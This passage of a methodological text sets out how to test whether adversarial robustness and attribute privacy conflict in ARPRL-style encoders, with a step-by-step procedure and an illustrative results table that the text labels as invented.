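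The tester finds δ and g using data from people whose attributes are known, then tests them on data from other people. A similar problem arises with changes made to fool the task classifier, because PGD normally uses the true label to compute them. The altered inputs can then reveal the label and, through it, a correlated attribute. Using the model's predicted label instead avoids this.

To find out whether robustness and privacy conflict, the tester needs encoders trained with neither the robustness term nor the privacy term, with each one alone, and with both. The weight on usefulness and the training schedule should stay fixed, and only one of the other weights should change at a time. ARPRL's weights add up to 1, so changing one changes at least one other, and the tester needs to give each term an independent weight instead.

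Each setting also needs several runs, because training against an opponent gives different results each time. At the speed reported for CelebA, five runs of all four encoders would take about 210 hours, or about nine days on one machine, which is feasible for a research group. This estimate takes into account that the robustness term accounts for three fifths of the training time.

### A test procedure

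1. Write down what the attacker has: the encoder, labelled representations and background facts. Use the same assumptions for both attacks, and include a test in which the attacker has everything.
2. Divide the people into separate sets for training the encoder, training the attackers, choosing among them and final testing.
3. Train encoders with neither term, each term alone and both, at least five times each. Pick the stopping point by a rule fixed in advance, then freeze the encoder.
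4. Train the task classifier and measure clean accuracy for each class.
5. Attack encoder and classifier together with long PGD runs, restarts, a loss that doesn't fade, and an attack that needs no gradient. Average over any randomness. Count an input as robust only if every attack fails, and check that accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows.
6. Scale the representations and train new attribute attackers, from a linear classifier to a large network. Choose the best on the validation set and report its advantage on the test set.
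7. Repeat step 6 with altered inputs, without using u to alter them.
8. Compare the results with an attacker who has the same background facts but no representation. Report the most confident guesses and the worst-affected groups.
9. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and leakage for the same frozen encoder, with the spread between runs. Then vary one weight and plot robust accuracy against leakage.

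The following results are invented to show how to read such a test. Every combination of label and attribute is equally common, so an attacker without the representation guesses the attribute correctly 50% of the time. Each figure is an average over five runs, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

| Terms in training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ten-step PGD | Robust, all attacks | u inferred, classifier from training | u inferred, new attackers | u inferred, altered inputs |
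|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92% | 3% | 0% | – | 88% | 89% |
| Robustness | 88% | 62% | 55% | – | 91% | 92% |
| Privacy | 90% | 2% | 0% | 51% | 66% | 78% |
| Both | 85% | 58% | 47% | 52% | 70% | 74% |
| Both, privacy weight × 4 | 81% | 52% | 40% | 50% | 61% | 64% |

When strong tests replace weak ones, the fourth encoder's measured robust accuracy falls from 58% to 47%, and the attacker's advantage rises from 0.04 to 0.48.

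Adding the privacy term to a robust encoder lowers robust accuracy by 8 points and clean accuracy by 3 points. The standard error of a difference between two averages is about 2.1 points, so only the drop in robust accuracy is clear. Robust accuracy fell by 5 points more than clean accuracy, but that comparison involves four averages and has a standard error of about 3 points if their errors are independent. The owner would need more runs to tell whether the privacy term reduces robust accuracy more than clean accuracy.

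Adding the robustness term to a private encoder raises leakage on unaltered photographs from 66% to 70% and lowers it on altered ones from 78% to 74%. Each change is just under twice its standard error. If more runs confirmed these changes, robust training would make the attribute easier to infer from an ordinary photograph, but an attacker would gain less by altering the photograph.

The last two rows are points on the trade-off curve. Suppose a combination of two existing defences has 42% robust accuracy, and an attacker can infer the attribute from altered inputs with 69% accuracy. Neither joint encoder has exactly 69% inference accuracy, but interpolating linearly between them gives 43.5% robust accuracy at that level. The joint method's lead of 1.5 points is too small to distinguish from chance, so the owner would have no reason yet to prefer it.
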